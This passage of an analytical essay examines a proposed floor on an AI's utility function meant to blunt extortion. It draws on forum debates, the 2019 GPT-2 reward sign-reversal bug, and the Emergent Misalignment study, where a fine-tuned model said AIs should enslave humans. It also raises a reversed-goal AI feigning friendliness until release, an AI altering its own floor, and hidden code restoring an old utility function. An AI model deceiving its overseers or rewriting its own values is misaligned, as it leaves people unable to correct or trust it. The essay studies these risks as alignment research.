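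The same commenter suggested that a more patient extorter could let the agent raise its utility as high as it likes before threatening to take everything away. If the agent has reached +9,800, the floor at −200 is 10,000 units below it, so a 1% threat again has a limit of 100.

This restores the old limit, but a concession of 100 now takes the world from +9,800 to +9,700, whereas at the start it left the world as badly off as extinction would. The floor still helps, because it lowers the limit from 198 and means an executed threat need only take the world to −200. The commenter added that an agent with such a high utility might also be better able to resist.

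An agent that expects the extorter to strike once utility reaches some level b might stop growing at a lower level a, which reminded the commenter of human loss aversion. With b at +9,800 and q at 1%, stopping early would usually be a mistake, because the agent could grow to b, pay the full 100 and still be better off than at any level below +9,700. At a q of 90%, paying the full limit would leave it with only +800, so stopping anywhere between +800 and +9,800 would be better. Armstrong answered that the agent can wait to grow beyond b until it is sure the extorter can't interfere, and that it doesn't need different values to do so. This works if the agent loses little by waiting and can eventually become secure, but neither is certain.

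Another commenter compared the floor to capping the intensity of pain someone can feel. That would blunt threats of torture, but an extorter could still threaten to kill. An agent that maximizes the sum of its utility over its lifetime would lose all its future utility if it died, so it might well give in. For example, an agent that expects 10 units a year for 1,000 years would lose 10,000 units by dying, so it would give up as much as 100 units to avoid a 1% chance of death. The floor can't help, because Armstrong's conditions require z to lie below anything that could happen by accident, and an AI can be destroyed by accident.

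Whether this objection matters depends on what the agent values. If U measures how things go for humanity, the agent's own destruction is bad only to the extent that it harms humanity. Even if it caused human extinction, the harm would be 100, and a 1% threat would extract 1. The objection applies to an agent whose utility accumulates only while it is running, but a designer has good reasons not to build one anyway.

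### What an upper bound would fix and cost

The reader who raised the infinite carrot proposed fixing it by cutting off U′ or U″ at the top as well as the bottom. With an upper bound M, no threat can extract more than q × (M − z). If M is +1,000 and z is −200, a 1% threat extracts at most 12, however long the extorter waits, and a 1% offer to an agent at 0 extracts at most 10.

An upper bound would also fix a more basic problem, which is that the expected utilities Armstrong's agent compares may not exist if U is unbounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, the mathematician Peter de Blanc (2009) considers an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce. These probabilities may shrink as the programs get longer, but each must stay above a positive lower limit that a computer could calculate for that program. The agent's utility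 depends on what it perceives, and a computer can find perceptions with arbitrarily high utility.

De Blanc then picks out a series of environments that provide larger and larger utilities. Some short programs produce enormous numbers, and as the limit on program length rises, the largest number a program can produce grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. This growth more than offsets the shrinking probabilities, much as the mugger's 3^^^^3 did. The expected utility of every policy is then a sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1, so it is either infinite or undefined.

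A floor solves only part of this problem. If nothing counts as worse than z, the negative part of the sum is finite, so the expected utility is no longer undefined. But by the theorem it must then be infinite, and this is true for every policy. An agent with U′ would therefore find giving in and refusing equally good, so its concession limit would be meaningless.

If utility is bounded above and below, every expected utility is finite. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc had already concluded that, in a simpler setting, a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The later theorem assumes that an agent's utility depends only on its perceptions, which de Blanc acknowledges is questionable. Such an agent is like a person who cares about seeing their family well but not about the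 family itself. The theorem does not apply to an AI that cares about humanity itself, and whether that AI's expected utilities are finite depends on the details of its utility function.

*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes another argument for bounded utility, by the economist Robert Aumann. Without a bound, an agent would have to be reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. It would have to give up even a long and happy life for a gamble that offers a tiny chance of some enormous prize and death otherwise.

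Armstrong was unwilling to add an upper bound. "Ah, but we would like an infinite carrot", he replied. He thought that cutting off U at the top would almost guarantee that we never get more than that. The agent tries to stay as far from z as possible, so a mistaken utility there matters little. But it tries to reach the upper bound, where it would stop improving the world. Setting M at a million postpones that point, but once the agent is near it, a 1% threat can extract about 10,000 in utility.

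A bound that the utility approaches but never reaches would cost less. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends such a function for a different purpose, to produce AIs that humans could cheaply pay not to rebel. In its running example, an AI with a wealth of w dollars has a utility of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This AI always has something to strive for, because more money is always better for it. But its utility never reaches 1, which limits how much even an infinite reward can sway it. It therefore prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of all the resources in the universe. Forethought notes that this also protects the AI from outsiders who might try to hire it away, because they cannot make up for a less credible offer by offering more.

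But the function has no floor, and it falls exponentially as w becomes negative. Forethought gives the example of an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, where w is the number of blue ones minus the number of red ones. This AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones, which an extorter could easily exploit. The utility of 2,000 red paperclips is 1 − e^20, or about −485 million, so a one-in-100-million chance of them has an expected utility of about −4.85. Having 177 red paperclips has about the same utility, so the AI would accept up to about that many for certain to avoid the risk. If it counted no outcome as worse than 500 red paperclips, it would accept less than a thousandth of a red paperclip. So even an agent with a well-chosen upper bound needs a floor. Forethought does not propose one, but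 it advises companies not to give this kind of risk aversion to an AI that simply maximizes welfare.

### Extorters who do not believe in the floor

A floor can change what an extorter threatens only if the extorter believes the AI has one. Tobias Baumann argues in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that, in general, a threat depends on what the threatener thinks the victim cares about, not on what the victim actually cares about.

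Suppose an extorter demands 50 and threatens a 1% chance of −10,000. An agent without a floor pays, because it will give up to 100 to avoid the threat. An agent with the floor refuses, because it will give at most 2. If the extorter had known about the floor and threatened only −200, refusing would carry an expected loss of 2. But if the extorter doesn't believe in the floor, it still threatens −10,000, and refusing carries an expected loss of 100 as measured by U, twice the 50 that the other agent lost. The floor has also created a 1% chance of the kind of outcome it was supposed to prevent, which the other agent avoided by paying.

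If every extorter would otherwise collect 50, the floor lowers the average loss only if more than about 51% of extorters believe in it, because the victim loses at most 2 to each one who does and 100 to each one who doesn't. This threshold depends on the invented numbers. It would be about 10% with a demand of 90 and about 92% with a demand of 10. Baumann's own scheme, which gives extorters something harmless to threaten instead, is safer in this respect, because a victim that nobody believes still responds to threats against its original goal as it did before.

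Extorters have good reason to doubt an agent that claims to have a floor. An agent that cares about everything U measures would gain by making the same claim, since anyone who believed it would threaten no worse than −200. According to Miller and colleagues, an AI that changes its utility function to influence others would do better still if it could convince them without changing, so the others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. An AI could show its code, or a group of AIs could agree on a program that reads each one's code and reveals only its utility function. Even then, an AI might have hidden something in its code that later restores its old utility function.

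Refusing demands is also evidence of a floor, but it is hard to fake. An agent without a floor would face an expected loss of 100 if it refused the demand for 50, so it would bluff this way only if it expected to meet many more extorters who had heard about the refusal.

Armstrong's proposal avoids part of the difficulty because the designers build the floor in from the start, so the AI never has to persuade anyone that it has changed. Baumann recommends the same for his scheme, and adds that advanced AIs may be able to simulate one another faithfully, so an extorter could check for itself. Designers who want to rely on a floor should therefore make it easy to verify before the AI meets anyone who might threaten it.

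Making the floor public may provoke extorters, however. Baumann warns that if a change makes threats less profitable, threateners have a reason to punish it, to deter others from making the same change. They would aim the punishment at the original goal, because the victim still cares about that goal while deciding whether to change. An extorter could threaten the designers with an outcome worth −10,000 if they install a floor, and the designers, who have no floor themselves, would have to take this seriously. Baumann does not consider this a decisive objection to such changes. The threat also requires an extorter that is already powerful while the designers are still at work.

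The AI might raise the floor its designers set. Baumann discusses a similar worry about his own scheme, that an agent which has changed its goals to deflect threats may want to change them again. An agent with U′ and z at −200 could still lose 2 to a 1% threat. If it raised the floor to −150 and extorters knew, it would lose at most 1.5, and an executed threat would stop at −150. It could keep raising the floor until it no longer cared enough about disasters that happen without any extorter. To prevent this, the designers could make the AI value keeping its utility function as it is, though Baumann notes that nobody knows quite how to implement such a commitment.

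### Whether a better decision theory makes the floor unnecessary

Some commenters thought designers should not tamper with the AI's values at all. One called extortion a red herring and argued that an AI whose utility matches our values will be exactly as open to extortion as it is rational to be. If another AI credibly threatened to destroy the universe, he would want his own AI to prevent it, which would probably mean cooperating. The floor still allows this, because if everyone's death is at −100, that threat counts in full under U′. The floor changes only the response to threats of something much worse than destruction.

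His more general claim is harder to accept. It assumes that an AI with the right values will also respond to threats in the right way. But an agent that merely compares c with q × D encourages the threats it then gives in to, even if its values match ours exactly.

Another commenter accepted that the floor might be a good idea but argued against building it into the AI. The designers arrived at the floor by using some decision theory, a general method for choosing actions. If they give the AI that method, the commenter argued, it will find the floor or something at least as good. Baumann describes how this might work with updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its whole policy in advance instead of the best action at each moment. If the best policy for achieving U is to act on modified values in certain situations, an updateless agent will do that without anyone rewriting its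 utility function.

Armstrong replied that nobody had such a decision theory yet, which was why he was coming up with hacks. That justifies a stopgap, but a floor may be hard to remove once it has served its purpose. If the AI later discovers a sound way of dealing with extortion, it will use the discovery to pursue U′. It will have no reason to restore U, because under U′ nothing below −200 is any worse than −200. The designers would have to arrange for the removal in advance, in a way that extorters could not use to get the floor removed early.

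## Should human extinction lie above or below the floor?

Armstrong wanted human extinction to count in full, but he said so explicitly only after a commenter on his 2017 post described a blackmailer who wants a pony. The blackmailer, who can tamper with the AI's sensors, tells the AI that a large asteroid is on a collision course with Earth and offers to reveal whether it is real in exchange for the pony. The AI's designer estimates that she is bluffing in 99% of cases, which makes the bottom of the utility function about a hundred times more likely to come up through extortion than through a real impact. The designer therefore instructs the AI to disregard any data about approaching asteroids, which defeats the extortion but also means the AI would ignore a real asteroid.

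Armstrong replied that a fatal asteroid is well above z, and that complete human extinction is above it too. The commenter had asked for a couple of examples of outcomes bad enough to lie below z, but Armstrong gave none in his reply.

The designer in the story does something more drastic than installing a floor. An agent with a floor still looks at the data and only limits how bad it thinks an impact would be. On the made-up scale, the present world is at 0, extinction is at −100, and the worst outcome a hostile agent could arrange is at −10,000. A 1% chance of a real asteroid is therefore an expected loss of 1. Giving up a pony is a much smaller loss, so an AI with a floor at −200 would hand it over. An AI with a floor at −10, far above extinction, would count the expected loss as 0.1 and still hand over the pony.

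The two floors lead to different choices only when the precaution has a large downside. Suppose the AI could launch a mission that would deflect the asteroid if there is one, but launching it would make the outcome worse by 0.5. The AI launches the mission with the floor at −200 but not with the floor at −10, which leaves a 1% chance that everyone dies.

It can also be hard to tell an extorter from someone passing on bad news. The stranger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* tells Pascal that humanity will perish within years unless Pascal does what he says. When Pascal accuses him of trying to mug him, the stranger answers that he is only giving a warning. If he is telling the truth, this isn't extortion, because Pascal would have been no better off if the stranger had kept quiet. An AI that takes extinction less seriously because extorters might threaten to cause it will also take honest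 warnings of extinction less seriously.

### Frequency and magnitude

Armstrong had told the commenters that a floor is rational if its designers are reasonably certain that extortion is more likely than anything else to bring about the outcomes at the bottom of the utility function.

The commenter with the pony objected that the designers' estimate would be very uncertain, because it concerns the extreme tail of a distribution, where rare events that nobody foresaw cause most of the damage. The commenter also objected that the test depends only on how often something happens, not on how bad it is.

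Another commenter rejected the premise because he thought that the bottom parts of utility functions are extremely common in natural circumstances, with nobody behind them to reason or trade with. Armstrong asked him to consider a broadly utilitarian view that adds up everyone's welfare, so that any small harm can be multiplied again and again. The commenter asked why that would imply extortion and not simple poverty. Armstrong answered that somebody is creating all those harms on purpose, with a fraction of the resources of the cosmos. The commenter replied that there must then be a limit to the harm those resources can produce, and asked why an AI should treat many small harms differently from one large one.

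Armstrong's floor treats many small harms the same as one large harm of equal total size. U measures the whole outcome, so a million harms of 0.001 each take the world from 0 to −1,000, below a floor at −200, just as a single harm of 1,000 would. This gives some support to the commenter's point about poverty. Ordinary misery that could never bring U down to −200 on one planet might do so across thousands of planets. The designers would have to choose z for the largest civilization the AI might ever look after, not for the Earth as it is now.

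A calculation with invented numbers supports the objection about magnitude. Suppose the floor is at −10 and the agent will meet three extorters. Each can threaten a loss of 20 with a probability of 10%, and each demands the most the agent will concede. The agent gives up 2 to each extorter without the floor and 1 with it, so the floor saves 3 in all. The agent also faces a 10% chance that an asteroid will cause extinction, and it could remove this risk by giving up 2. Removing the risk is worth 10, but with the floor the agent values it at only 1 and does nothing, which leaves it 8 worse off. The floor passes the test, because extorters would push the world below −10 three times as often as asteroids would if the agent refused every demand, but it leaves the agent 5 worse off overall.

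Armstrong could fairly answer that this floor breaks his other condition, that nothing except a hostile AI should be able to push U below z. But his test also errs in the other direction. An agent that always gives in to threats never has one carried out against it, so extortion never takes its utility to the bottom. Applied literally, the test would then count against a floor, even for an agent that concedes 100 to every extorter it meets.

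*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* observes that many people have debated the rational response to Pascal's muggings, but that comparatively few have discussed principled thresholds of value or probability. The literature offers no rule for choosing z either. The one used here comes from no source and only writes out the losses and gains that Armstrong said designers could weigh. A floor pays if

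n × s > L.

Here n is the number of extorters the agent expects to meet, and s is what the floor saves it per extorter, both in concessions and in milder executed threats. L is the total loss from precautions that the floor makes the agent skip. A skipped precaution that would lower the probability of a harm of size D by Δp, but itself lower U by c, adds Δp × D − c to L. We measure s, L, D and c in units of U because U represents what the designers really care about. s can be negative, for instance if most extorters don't believe the agent has the floor and carry out their original threats when it refuses.

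For outcomes far below z, the rule gives nearly the same answer as Armstrong's test. Against a 1% threat of the worst outcome, a floor at −200 saves up to 98. If the same outcome has a 1% chance of happening by accident, preventing it is worth 100 but the agent values that at only 2, so the agent can lose up to 98 because of the floor. The magnitudes cancel, so comparing the probabilities is enough. They don't cancel if extorters threaten moderate harms and accidents cause extreme ones, as in the asteroid example. Raising the floor makes the outcomes below it more varied, so comparing probabilities alone becomes less reliable.

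### Floors at −10, −100 and −200

The table compares several floors on the made-up scale. Suppose humanity faces certain extinction unless the agent takes a gamble that either restores the present world or leads to the worst outcome. The last column gives the lowest chance of restoring the present world at which the agent accepts the gamble.

| Floor | Concession limit, 1% threat of the worst outcome | Concession limit, 1% threat of extinction | Counted value of removing a 0.1% chance of extinction | Chance it demands before it gambles |
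|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 99% |
| −1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| −200 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| −100 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | any chance at all |
| −10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | any chance at all |

A floor anywhere near extinction provides most of the protection. Raising the floor from −200 to −100 saves only 1 more, and raising it to −10 saves another 0.9. But with the floor at −10, the agent values preventing extinction at a tenth of its real worth. It would give up less than 0.01 to remove a 0.1% chance of extinction, although removing that chance is worth 0.1.

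The agent would also take new risks. Suppose a project has an even chance of succeeding or of killing everyone. Under U, the project is worth starting only if success would bring a gain of more than 100. With a floor at −10, the agent would start it for any gain above 10.

The floor at −10 would be of little use against someone like the mugger in the pub, though one might still want it because it is the only one that reduces what an extorter can get by threatening extinction. Bostrom estimates that extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives. If there is one chance in a billion that the mugger is right, obeying him saves an expected ten million lives, and a floor at a tenth of extinction reduces this only to a million. An agent that refuses to give up even one life for such a small chance needs a floor at a loss of a billion lives. It would then regard extinction as no worse than a disaster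 that kills about one in eight of the people now alive.

The last column of the table gives a reason to put the floor below −100. According to U, an agent facing certain extinction should gamble only if the chance of the present world is at least 99%. At 99%, the gamble has an expected utility of −100, the same as extinction. With a floor at −200, the agent will accept even odds, although the expected utility of that gamble under U is −5,000. With a floor at −100, the worst outcome counts as no worse than extinction, so the agent will accept a one-in-a-million chance of the present world, with the worst outcome otherwise.

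The agent can make similar mistakes when extinction is far from certain. Suppose a technology would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% but has a 1% chance of causing the worst outcome. The expected benefit is 5 and the expected harm is 100, so the agent should not use it. With a floor at −200, the agent counts the harm as only 2 and uses the technology. It would need a floor below −500 to decide correctly. With a floor at −1,000, it counts the harm as 10 and refuses, but it would also concede five times as much to extorters as with a floor at −200.

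There are nevertheless two reasons to prefer a floor of −100 to one of −200. *Factors of extortion scenarios* models an extorter that chooses the size of its threat. Suppose the extorter can kill everyone and its threats are 1% credible. If the floor is at −200, it can extract 1 by threatening extinction and 2 by threatening something twice as bad, so it has a reason to develop ways of doing worse things than killing. If the floor is at −100, it would gain nothing by developing them.

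The other reason is that a lower floor could lead the agent to concede human extinction. With a floor at −200, it will accept extinction to avoid a floor-level threat that is more than 50% likely. If the floor is at −100, no threat counts as worse than extinction, so the agent won't concede extinction to avoid any threat that is less than certain.

A floor just below extinction, at −101 for example, keeps most of these advantages. An extorter gains only 1% more leverage by threatening something worse than extinction. The agent would also choose extinction over an outcome that was certain to be worse. But the difference in value is so small that it hardly affects gambles. An agent facing certain extinction would accept any gamble with more than about a 1% chance of survival, even if losing meant something far worse than extinction.

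### Extinction without an extorter

Putting the floor at −10 might still pay if extorters were the main cause of extinction. The rule allows a rough estimate of how common they would have to be. Compare floors at −100 and −10. An extorter that threatens extinction with a probability of 1% can extract 1 under the lower floor and 0.1 under the higher one, so the higher floor saves 0.9. Now take a precaution that removes one percentage point of accidental extinction risk, which is worth 1. With the floor at −10, the agent skips it if it costs more than 0.1. If its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average loss is

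∫ (1 − c) dc from 0.1 to 1, which comes to about 0.4.

The higher floor is therefore worthwhile only if the threats of extinction add up, in percentage points, to at least 45% of the accidental risk the agent could remove. If the agent could remove 10 points of accidental risk, for example, there would have to be at least five extorters with 1% threats. This calculation favours the floor because it assumes that every extorter knows about it and lowers its demand to match.

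Natural causes contribute little to the accidental risk. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. At a natural extinction risk of 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. At 0.1% per century it would have been about 14%, so the record is compatible with a risk of that size but not a much larger one. Only survivors can do this calculation, which makes the record somewhat weaker evidence than it seems.

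The record offers very little evidence about new technologies. Greaves (2023) writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity arguably faces very significant existential risks, and names nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI as likely sources. Any of the three could cause a catastrophe without an extorter. A pandemic can start by accident, and an AI can kill people without wishing to harm them. Yudkowsky (2017) writes in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that most simple goals would lead a powerful enough AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills us. Incompetence or indifference could therefore cause extinction, so extinction lies above the floor by Armstrong's own condition.

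Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. Governments keep them largely to make threats, and in the Cuban missile crisis each side could see the other as the extorter. A nuclear war might begin as an executed threat or as a false alarm, and it might be hard to tell which. An agent that discounted the harm from nuclear war because it would usually result from threats would also do too little to prevent false alarms.

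Several other outcomes may be about as bad as extinction. Greaves lists a war or pandemic that leaves a small population permanently at subsistence level, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people. She therefore suggests defining an existential catastrophe as any event that is close to as bad as premature extinction, or worse. An agent with a floor at −10 assigns the same value to all of these outcomes and to much smaller disasters. Suppose civilization has collapsed and the world is at −30. The agent can leave it there or try a remedy that restores the present world with a probability of 10% and otherwise kills the survivors. The remedy has an expected utility of −90 according to U, but the agent counts the collapse as −10 and the remedy as −9, so it tries the remedy.

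Greaves also warns that people disagree about whether premature extinction would be enormously bad. The claim follows naturally if the value of a future is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is less clear if making people happier matters but creating more happy people does not. If reducing suffering has very strong priority, extinction may not be bad at all, and some writers would welcome it because of what humans do to other animals.

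If the designers hold such a view, extinction might be at −1 on their scale instead of −100, and a floor of −2 would be low enough to sit below it. But a permanent totalitarian regime under which most people have very bad lives might be far below −2, and it could come about without anyone making a threat. Those designers would have to choose z by looking at the worst accidents on their own scale. Greaves likewise says that people who don't think extinction is very bad need some other benchmark for her definition.

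### One label for "dead or worse"

Yudkowsky has a different worry, which leads him to treat extinction and everything worse as the same. He wants the design of an AI to be far from any design that could produce an outcome worse than extinction. An AI that maximizes V, an exact description of what humans value, differs by only a minus sign from one that maximizes −V. In a badly designed system, a cosmic ray that changes a single bit might turn one into the other. He also mentions the danger of extortion aimed at the lowest point of V. In both cases, the designers have made an outcome more likely by specifying it as something to avoid.

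He doesn't ask for the same distance from extinction, because he thinks that distance can't be achieved. An AI powerful enough to save the world would be able to destroy it if somebody removed its internal limits. He compares this to a calculator. One that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very similar to one that gets −34, but people don't worry much about the similarity and just try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. He thinks this is plausibly the best anyone can do about ordinary extinction risks.

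He thinks outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller target, because an AI would have to want or identify those particular outcomes. That makes it feasible to stay well away from them, and they are so bad that even a tiny probability of them is worth removing. He says only that they seem to be such a small target, and adds that "we sure hope so".

Yudkowsky recommends against giving an early "Task AGI", a generally capable AI that carries out limited tasks for human operators, a complete description of human values, especially the part that identifies what people dislike more than death. If the AI avoids all side effects its operators haven't approved, it will avoid the terrible ones without needing a description of them. He also advises against giving it the goal of learning all human values, since the information that identifies the best outcomes also identifies the worst.

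He sees a possible exception for an AI that learns from human-labeled examples. The labelers could use a single label for everything that is "dead or worse" and another for bad fates short of death, which the AI would notice and describe to its operators.

An agent that has learned this label responds to threats like an agent with a floor at −100. But the two can behave very differently if a fault reverses the sign of U′, because each then tries to reach its floor or anything below it. With a floor at −200, the agent would have to create a future worse than extinction, whereas with a floor at −100, killing everyone would be enough. A floor at −101, which looked attractive against extorters, is as bad as −200 in this respect, because extinction would not reach it.

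But even a floor at −100 gives less protection than the single label. U′ is the larger of U and z, so a program that calculates U′ will normally contain all of U. An error that removed the cutoff and also reversed the sign would produce an agent that aims for −10,000. If the training works as intended, an AI trained with the single label wouldn't contain the information it needs to find that outcome.

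That condition may be hard to meet. A commenter on the original Arbital version of the essay, *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, found it hard to imagine a way of learning what humans value that doesn't reveal just as much about what they disvalue. To learn whether someone values not being in pain, one has to compare it with being in pain. The single label removes comparisons only among the worst cases. An AI that has learned from milder cases that more pain is worse than less, and longer pain worse than shorter, could still work out how the worst cases compare. Yudkowsky concedes that simple errors might still lead such an AI to the true V, and claims only that the label would put the AI substantially further from it.

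The labelers also have to agree on what counts as "dead". Greaves argues that the disappearance of the human species need not be a catastrophe if our descendants, or other intelligent and sentient beings, take our place and live well. If the labelers used "dead or worse" for every future without Homo sapiens, the AI would fight such a welcome transition as hard as the worst possible outcome.

Another reader raised the problem shown in the last column of the table. If a choice between extinction and something worse arises naturally, an AI with a floor at −100 will be indifferent. The reader thought this would also apply to individuals. A severely ill patient might beg for death, and the AI would refuse because there is some chance, however small, that the patient will enjoy life again. The AI would reason about a doomed humanity in the same way.

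The objection is weaker against a Task AGI than against the AI Armstrong had in mind. A Task AGI has human operators who can still tell extinction from something worse, and who can choose for it as long as they are alive and the AI describes the options properly. Armstrong's AI is meant to pursue humanity's good by itself, possibly when it has no time to ask anyone or nobody is left to ask. It therefore needs some preference for extinction over worse outcomes, which requires a floor below −100. How far below depends on how often it would face such choices when no extorter is involved. The reader likewise thought his objection mattered only to the extent that reality is likely to put an AI in such a bad position.

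## 2019 onwards: can outcomes worse than extinction arise without a threat?

A floor below extinction does little harm as long as almost nothing except a deliberate threat can take the world below it. Armstrong tried to ensure this by setting z so low that incompetence, indifference, chance or an AI that minimizes U would almost never take the world there. A programming error that reverses the sign of an AI's goal could produce such a minimizer without any extorter. Researchers at OpenAI made this kind of error on a small scale in 2019.

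### A reversed sign

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes their method. People see four continuations of a passage and choose the best. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any continuation a score r. Further training then adjusts GPT-2 to write high-scoring text.

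A model that pursues r alone soon finds nonsense that happens to score well. The paper prints samples from a test without any safeguard, and they consist of strings like "easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for departing from what the original GPT-2 would have written. Let K be the size of the departure (the logarithm of how much likelier the new model makes a text than the old one did) and β the weight of the penalty. Training then maximizes the average of

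r − βK.

While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. If the bug had only turned the whole expression around, training would have maximized −r + βK. The model would then have earned credit for unnatural text as well as for gloomy text, and the result would probably have been gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The published account gives no formula for the error, but the behavior it describes fits

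−r − βK,

where the two reversals of the penalty cancel and only the reversal of r remains.

According to the paper, the best possible policy under the correct objective writes each continuation y with a probability proportional to ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where ρ(y) is its probability under the original GPT-2. Reversing r changes this to ρ(y) × e^(−r(y)/β). Suppose the original model finds two continuations equally likely and their scores differ by 5β. A correctly trained model prefers the better one by 148 to 1, and a reversed model prefers the worse one by the same ratio. Both still avoid text that the original GPT-2 would almost never produce, which is why the reversed model wrote natural language.

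Labelers had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if it expressed a positive attitude, so the reversed model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocuous the passage it started from. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper, calls the output "maximally bad". It suggests letting any labeler stop a training run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line.

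The output was maximally bad only on the scale set by the instructions, and explicit text is not a catastrophe. But the reversed model reached the bottom of that scale even though the training signal was rough. Two labelers choosing among four continuations agreed only 38% of the time on this task, compared with 25% for random choices. If the instructions had treated explicit text as no worse than sad text, as a floor would, the reversed training would not have favored explicit text over sad text.

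### Could the same bug matter in a powerful AI?

In 2020 the incident prompted a debate on an AI safety forum. The person who started it had assumed that outcomes worse than death would require "some form of negative miracle", but now wondered whether a sign error in a far more capable system could cause them.

One commenter put the probability of an outcome worse than extinction arising without a threat near zero. The commenter argued that an AI with a reversed goal would make the world as bad as possible for humans only if it had a correct description of what they value. Otherwise it would use them for fuel and building material. Nearly everything about the AI would have to be right except for one bit, and people who think about building such systems already look out for that bit. The commenter made an exception for AIs modeled on humans, such as uploaded brains that had gone through a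 harsh selection process, because human minds are capable of torture.

GPT-2 is some evidence against the claim that nearly everything must be right, since a crude description was enough to find the category people had marked as worst. But the commenter also pointed out that the output was far from maximally bad in any wider sense. An AI programmer trained on a reversed reward would write garbage code, which is mostly harmless. An AI has to be good at many things before it can do great harm, and a reversed reward would usually stop it from learning them.

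A second commenter put the chance that a system trained from scratch on the negative of the intended objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million. He thought it would most likely fail to learn at all, as had happened to him many times. He didn't go lower because he distrusts very small probabilities. He thought the bug was more plausible in an AI that already knows a lot about the world and is then given a goal as a program, which it interprets literally. He seriously doubted that anyone would build AI this way, and if they did, he would worry more about the general difficulty of writing down the right goal.

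GPT-2 falls between his two cases. It had learned to write before anyone gave it a reward, and developers still train chatbots in that order. A reversed reward therefore acts on a system that already has skills, which weakens the argument that the system would be too incompetent to do harm. It also weakens his reply to someone who asked whether a reversed AI could pretend to be friendly until its release. He had answered that deception takes time to learn, unless the abilities are there before the goal. But the reward changes such a model gradually, and its outputs go wrong early enough for people to notice if they are looking. He said that OpenAI had turned its system off, but the training had already finished.

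A third participant lowered his estimate from roughly one in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, to about one in 30,000 because of the argument about noticing. He wrote that an important AI might learn faster than expected, or the people in charge might be grossly negligent. He considered even one in a million far too high for something this bad, especially as an extra hour spent reading the code could have caught OpenAI's bug. The second commenter replied that other people would be writing the code, and that warning them about this bug might convince them that worries about AI are crazy. He thought such a warning would do more harm than good even if the probability were one in 30,000.

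Elsewhere on the forum, one participant expected developers of such an important system to have tools that catch an obvious sign error. Another answered that disasters happen when safeguards that each fail occasionally all fail at once. The error can also arise after release. For example, a programmer might reverse the meaning of a yes-or-no setting in a database without updating the programs that read it, and a system that is still learning would start working against its own target.

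All these probabilities are personal judgments, and the only incident behind them is the one with GPT-2. They can still illustrate what a floor would do on the made-up scale, where the worst outcome is at −10,000. The table treats each probability as the chance of the worst outcome, which is harsher than the second commenter's estimate, which was about everyone being killed.

| Chance of the worst outcome | Value of removing it | Counted value with a floor at −200 |
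|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.067 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 0.33 | 0.0067 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

An AI designing its own successor could give it a reversed goal by mistake. Suppose an extra round of checks would remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of an outcome valued at −10,000. The checks would add 0.1 in expected value, as much as removing a 0.1% chance of extinction. With a floor at −200, the AI would value them at only 0.002 and skip them if their downsides were any larger than that, so it could lose up to 0.098 in expected value.

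Against a single extorter with a 1% threat of the worst outcome, the same floor saves up to 98, a thousand times as much. The floor is worth this loss if the AI has more than about one chance in a thousand of meeting such an extorter. The designers could also avoid the loss by requiring the checks in a separate rule, since they know about this type of error in advance, but they can't write such a rule for errors nobody has thought of.

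The participants also disagreed about whether acting on a one-in-a-million chance of a bug amounts to paying Pascal's mugger. The second commenter said that if a mugger claimed to be God, he would put the chance of that being true at about one in a million and still not pay. Someone objected that the comparison is misleading, because people refuse muggers partly to avoid becoming profitable to threaten. Taking precautions against a bug doesn't make it more frequent. The second commenter answered that he would also refuse in the religious version, where nobody is exploiting him. If the objector is right, an agent should treat a threatened −10,000 differently from an accidental one, but a floor counts both as −200.

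### Harmful behavior from narrow training

A model can also turn hostile without a reversed sign. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked it eight selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, whereas the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, so the insecure code alone can't explain the hostility.

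Checking the code for sign errors would not have caught this, because the training worked as intended and the problem was how the model generalized from the examples. The first commenter's "everything right except one bit" therefore looks like too narrow a picture of how values can go wrong. But the experiment is weak evidence that an AI could come to minimize U. Most of the answers to the selected questions were not hostile, and the hostile ones were text in a conversation, not steps towards the worst possible world. An AI that wants to rule or kill humans is extremely dangerous, but killing everyone takes the world to −100, still above a floor at −200. The result should therefore raise the estimated chance of extinction by accident more than the chance of something far worse.

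### Suffering that nobody intends

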